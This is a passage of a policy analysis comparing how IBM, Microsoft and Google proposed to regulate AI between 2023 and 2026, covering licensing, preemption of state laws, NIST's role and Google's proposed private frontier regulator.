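A narrow threshold is less help to a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Such a company would need its first licence just as its model became good enough to compete, and would apply to an agency its rivals already knew well. A compute threshold would also cover more developers as computing power got cheaper, unless the agency kept raising it.

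Microsoft also replied that any qualified datacenter operator could get a licence, which answers the charge that the government would hand a few cloud companies a legal monopoly. Meeting the security standards would still be expensive, though, and easier for the largest cloud companies than for a new entrant.

IBM's argument against licensing is strongest for the most powerful open models, which neither reply would protect. Microsoft proposed confining the most powerful models to licensed datacenters, which would come close to banning developers from publishing those models' weights.

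Whether such a ban would be bad depends on the model. IBM argues that openness improves safety because more people can find and fix flaws. Its example is a technique for making models harder to misuse, which researchers could develop only because they had access to weights. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that the government can license airwaves because they are scarce, whereas capable open models are already free online. Both are good reasons not to license models like those in circulation, but weaker reasons to let a developer publish a far more dangerous one, since nobody can recall the weights if publishing them turns out to be a mistake.

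IBM had a commercial interest in its position. It sells AI mainly to other businesses, publishes open models of its own, and told the White House that companies should compete on how well they "tailor and deploy" AI. A company that makes its money this way benefits from cheap open models. Liability rules suit IBM too. In an October 2023 interview with Politico, reposted as *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, Krishna acknowledged that his preferred rules would expose IBM to legal risk. He said the risk was limited partly because IBM builds models primarily for companies that have a financial interest in obeying the law, while anyone can use ChatGPT. Montgomery wrote that her case against a new agency did not rest on "corporate self-interest". That may be true, but IBM's policy would cost IBM less than it would cost OpenAI, much as Microsoft's would bring business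 to licensed datacenters.

### IBM's statements in 2025 and 2026

In its February 2025 comments, IBM still wanted rules based on risk, but lighter ones. Montgomery had told the Senate in 2023 that companies "should be required" to assess high-risk uses. In the 2025 comments, which also bear her name, IBM called for "voluntary impact assessments" and opposed mandatory third-party audits. It still listed disclosure as a possible rule. Its most urgent request was for a federal law to preempt state AI laws, some of which it thought would "wreak havoc" on the industry.

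IBM had wanted preemption since 2023, when Montgomery listed it alongside new federal duties. The moratorium on state AI laws that Congress rejected in July 2025 included no such duties. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), Krishna nevertheless said he was sorry it had failed and that IBM had long advocated federal legislation. Asked what rules the federal government should impose, he pointed to existing laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance. At least in the edited interview, he named no new rule and kept little of the programme that Montgomery had presented two years earlier.

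Federal officials were examining models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national-security risks when Krishna gave an interview that PYMNTS (2026) dates to 5 May 2026. In the interview, published as Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he repeated that regulators of banking, healthcare and telecoms should look at the use case. He also said that the reviews would serve everybody well if officials reached a judgment within days or weeks, but that a "bloated bureaucracy" would hurt the United States in its race with other countries. His conditional support for the reviews was a notable concession, because officials who review a model for security risks are judging the technology, which IBM had asked Congress not to regulate. He stopped short of accepting a licence, since he didn't say whether officials should be able to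 refuse a release.

In *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* of 2 June, Krishna (2026) applauded the president's new order on AI and cybersecurity. He wrote about securing infrastructure and open-source software but did not mention model reviews.

IBM doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE AI proposals. Judging by its past statements, it has reason to dislike all three, since they regulate frontier models directly and leave stronger state laws in force. FRONTIER and MONITOR also rely on independent verification, which looks much like the mandatory outside audits that IBM opposed in 2025.

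## What does Google want instead of a new regulator?

From 2023 to 2025 Google wanted existing agencies to regulate AI, with technical help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. In March 2025 it also asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, without proposing binding federal duties to replace them. In June 2026 Google accepted the case for a new regulator, but proposed a private one, paid for by AI companies and overseen by a federal agency. Google didn't say whether this regulator could block a release.

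### The hub-and-spoke model

In *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, Kent Walker (2023), Google's president of global affairs, announced a company white paper on 19 May 2023, three days after Altman's testimony. In the white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Google asked governments to make regulators explain how their existing powers apply to AI. An agency that enforces discrimination law, for example, would publish guidance on how a company could show that its AI complied. Regulators would also report regularly on the skills and resources they lacked.

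Google wanted new duties for high-risk systems, which it defined as those whose intended uses could significantly harm people or property or endanger access to essential services. Such a system would come with documentation of its intended uses and known risks. Independent experts, who could be the company's own staff, would assess it, and the company would disclose the results apart from trade secrets. These proposals are close to IBM's precision regulation. Google also suggested that governments "consider thresholds" of size or capability above which a frontier model might need stricter oversight, but it didn't say who would provide that oversight.

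Google rejected Altman's proposed agency more directly that June, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that was collecting views on AI accountability. Google wanted a central agency like NIST to inform each sector's regulators, not a "Department of AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*. In this hub-and-spoke model, NIST would study the technology and give other agencies technical guidance on its risks, and those agencies would write and enforce the rules for their own industries. For instance, NIST might work out how to measure a model's error rate, and the FDA would decide what rate is acceptable in a medical device.

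Walker's reason was that AI would affect so many sectors that regulators needed to understand the nuances of each, according to Competition Policy International. A year later, in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, Walker (2024) added that the country has no "Department of Engines" and no single law for every use of electricity. He also wanted to "make every agency an AI agency", a phrase Montgomery had already used when speaking for IBM.

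Like IBM's point about railroads, the engine comparison is an argument only against an agency for every use of AI. The United States has no Department of Engines, but it has a Nuclear Regulatory Commission because reactors can do a kind of damage that other power plants can't. Walker may have seen some merit in a narrower regime in 2023. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023), a second-hand account of his interview with the Washington Post, reports that he called licensing large models worth exploring.

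The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected in its *Statement on Google's AI Principles* that the same AI might work as a therapist, an investment adviser and a taxi driver. It argued that splitting regulation of such a model among 20 agencies would create needless red tape and leave none of them with enough expertise to evaluate it. The complaint about red tape is overstated, since a bank supervisor would mostly regulate what the bank did with the model, but the point about expertise is stronger. Google's answer is to pool the expertise at NIST, which has the same weakness as Montgomery's advisory centre. As the Washington Examiner pointed out, NIST can't enforce anything unless Congress gives it new powers. If its testers found that a model could help design a pathogen, no other agency would clearly have the job of stopping the model's release.

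### What Google asked the White House for in March 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas for a national AI plan and received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. Google complained in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development".

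Google wanted a "unified national framework" focused on national security to replace the state laws, but it did not name any duties the framework would impose on developers. Its closest proposal to a federal standard was a voluntary programme at the Commerce Department. The department and NIST would create technical evaluations for major risks, write guidelines for developing more powerful models responsibly, and help a private testing industry grow.

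Google saw a role for government testing where officials know things that companies don't, such as how people build chemical or biological weapons. It also wanted other countries to accept the results of tests by a developer's home government. Fortune (2025) described this as a norm under which only the home government would evaluate a company's models in depth. This would spare American developers repeated inspections abroad, but foreign governments would rely on tests that American law didn't require.

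Google kept its 2023 approach to regulating uses of AI, but more grudgingly. It said regulators should build on each sector's existing rules and intervene directly "only where demonstrably necessary". Google contrasted autocorrect with healthcare software in an emergency room, but it no longer asked for independent risk assessments of high-risk systems.

Google wanted any duties a government imposed to fall on whoever had the most control over the relevant step. As in IBM's scheme, that was often the deployer, which would manage the risks of a particular use and monitor the system after deployment. The developer would give the deployer the information it needed to comply, such as how the model was trained.

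This is sensible so far, but Google added that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or end users, which doesn't follow from the principle of control. The developer largely decides what a model will refuse to do and how hard it is to get around the refusals. When someone gets around them and uses the model to help with a cyberattack, the developer may well have had more control over the failed safeguard than any deployer.

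Google also opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets, help competitors copy a product or show adversaries how to defeat a model's protections. It preferred model cards, which are summaries of a model's abilities and limits that developers already published by custom. Legislators could meet most of these objections by letting developers redact sensitive passages, so the objections are a stronger case for careful drafting than for having no disclosure law.

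These positions suit Google's business. It sells access to its models through its cloud service, so shifting responsibility to customers would reduce its legal risk, although it would still have a deployer's duties for its own Gemini chatbot. Complaining about foreign rules in its comments, Google also wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models, and a licence to train a model is such a checkpoint.

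### The developer, the bank and the utility

Under the 2025 proposals, the developer in the running example could train and release its model without telling the government. It might volunteer for federal tests, and it would give the bank and the utility whatever documentation they needed to satisfy their own regulators. State laws requiring it to publish a safety framework would no longer apply.

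The bank would answer to its existing supervisors for its mortgage decisions, much as it would under Microsoft's and IBM's plans. It is less clear whether the bank would also owe the extra duties that Google proposed for high-risk systems in 2023. Google acknowledged then that AI could worsen discrimination in lending, but it didn't list credit as a high-risk use, so those duties would depend on whether unfairly refusing someone a mortgage counts as significant harm.

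The utility's grid software easily fits the 2023 definition because a blackout cuts people off from an essential service, so Google's plan is clearer about the grid than IBM's. Google's plan would require documentation and an expert assessment, but not Microsoft's safety brake.

### Would preemption leave a gap?

A developer usually releases the same model across the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for the other forty-nine. By June 2024, Walker had counted more than 600 state AI bills. NetChoice (2025), a trade association whose members include Google, told the White House that a 50-state patchwork creates "impossible compliance burdens" and that start-ups were delaying their AI plans because of regulatory uncertainty. In its own filing, Google made the milder claim that fragmentation would slow AI development.

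The count of bills exaggerates the problem, because most bills never become law. The frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted impose similar duties, so a developer can probably reuse much of its compliance work across all three. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) concedes that most frontier labs already have safety frameworks, and that Google has supported state legislation requiring them. Start-ups have little to fear from laws aimed at the largest developers. A small firm selling hiring software might well struggle with fifty sets of employment rules, but Google's 2025 request was mainly about frontier models and would have done little to help such a firm.

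Google has a better argument from national security. Judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon takes classified knowledge, and federal agencies have far more of it than states do. The victims of an attack could also live in any state, wherever the developer was based. These are good reasons for federal testing and federal rules, but they don't justify removing state rules before the federal ones exist, since a state law that makes a developer publish its safety plan doesn't stop federal officials from testing the model.

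Opponents of preemption can point to the proposed 2025 moratorium, which came with no federal rules. In June of that year, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Reported lobbying is weaker evidence of a company's position than a signed filing. But if the report was right, Google's lobbyists were backing something much broader than the company had requested in March, because the moratorium wasn't limited to frontier models.

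The federal government has also struggled to keep its own testing body running. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Chris Fall resigned as head of CAISI, which is part of NIST, in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. If Congress had done what Google asked in 2025, the country would have depended heavily on voluntary tests by this office. Preemption is much easier to defend when the federal law is at least as demanding as the state laws it replaces, and Google's 2025 comments proposed no such law.

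### The private regulator Google proposed in 2026

Google offered a more substantial federal plan on 25 June 2026, citing frontier models' recent advances in cybersecurity and biology. It proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, with a board of independent directors and industry representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could oversee it. A FARO could pay market salaries and obtain security clearances for its staff, which would partly address Blumenthal's worry about an underfunded regulator.

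Every company that had developed a frontier model would become a member of the FARO. Google thought training compute was a poor measure of risk, but it accepted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until NIST or the FARO could write a standard based on capabilities. Microsoft had proposed the same sequence in 2023.

Each member would publish a safety framework covering its risk thresholds, its protection of unreleased weights and its plans for serious incidents. Independent auditors would check every year whether the member had followed its framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the member would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, auditors might also examine the models.

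Until then, a company could pass its audit by following a weak plan. It could also respond to the auditor's findings and propose fixes before the report became final. The report would go to the FARO in confidence, so the public might never learn which company had failed. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker, but Google wanted it for whole reports.

It is unclear how binding the scheme would be. Google compared the FARO to private bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members", yet Walker (2026) described the audits as "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Some of Google's examples are stricter than its plan. Lawyers can't practise without admission to the bar, and a brokerage can't deal with the public if it loses its membership of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices the securities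 business. A FARO with the same power would be licensing companies, though not individual models. Google didn't say whether the FARO could expel a developer or block a release.

Google was also less insistent about the states than in 2025. It wrote that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security, but did not say whether a state could require more than the FARO did.

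For models below the frontier, Google still relied mostly on existing law, although it asked for a few new federal mandates, such as suicide and self-harm protocols for chatbots and watermarks for AI-generated media. Tech Policy Press criticised the split between frontier and other models as a way of deciding which harms deserve special attention. The developer of the utility's model would join the FARO only if the model was a frontier one, but a much weaker model could still black out a city if it ran the grid badly.

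Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a related plan under his own name on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA that would test models itself. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, around 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States, according to Kahn. If a model then had to pass before its developer could sell it, the private body would in effect be issuing licences. But two weeks later, Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, were still discussing the FARO as Google's proposal.

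Hassabis hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nadella endorsed the idea. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who has generally opposed anything resembling a licensing regime, endorsed it more cautiously. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

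FINRA's record gives some reason to prefer Amodei's version. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy that advises securities litigators counted at least 13 that qualified. An AI version might be easier for the industry to capture, because FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, whereas a FARO would depend on a handful of labs and could hardly afford to lose one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted a voluntary start as pragmatic but wanted a clear timetable for making the system mandatory.

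Google's white paper predates the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, and it mentions none of the year's frontier bills. Its design most resembles the FRONTIER Act, which also uses private verifiers but adds a public regulator and an express power to block models. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement goes well beyond the attestation Google proposed.
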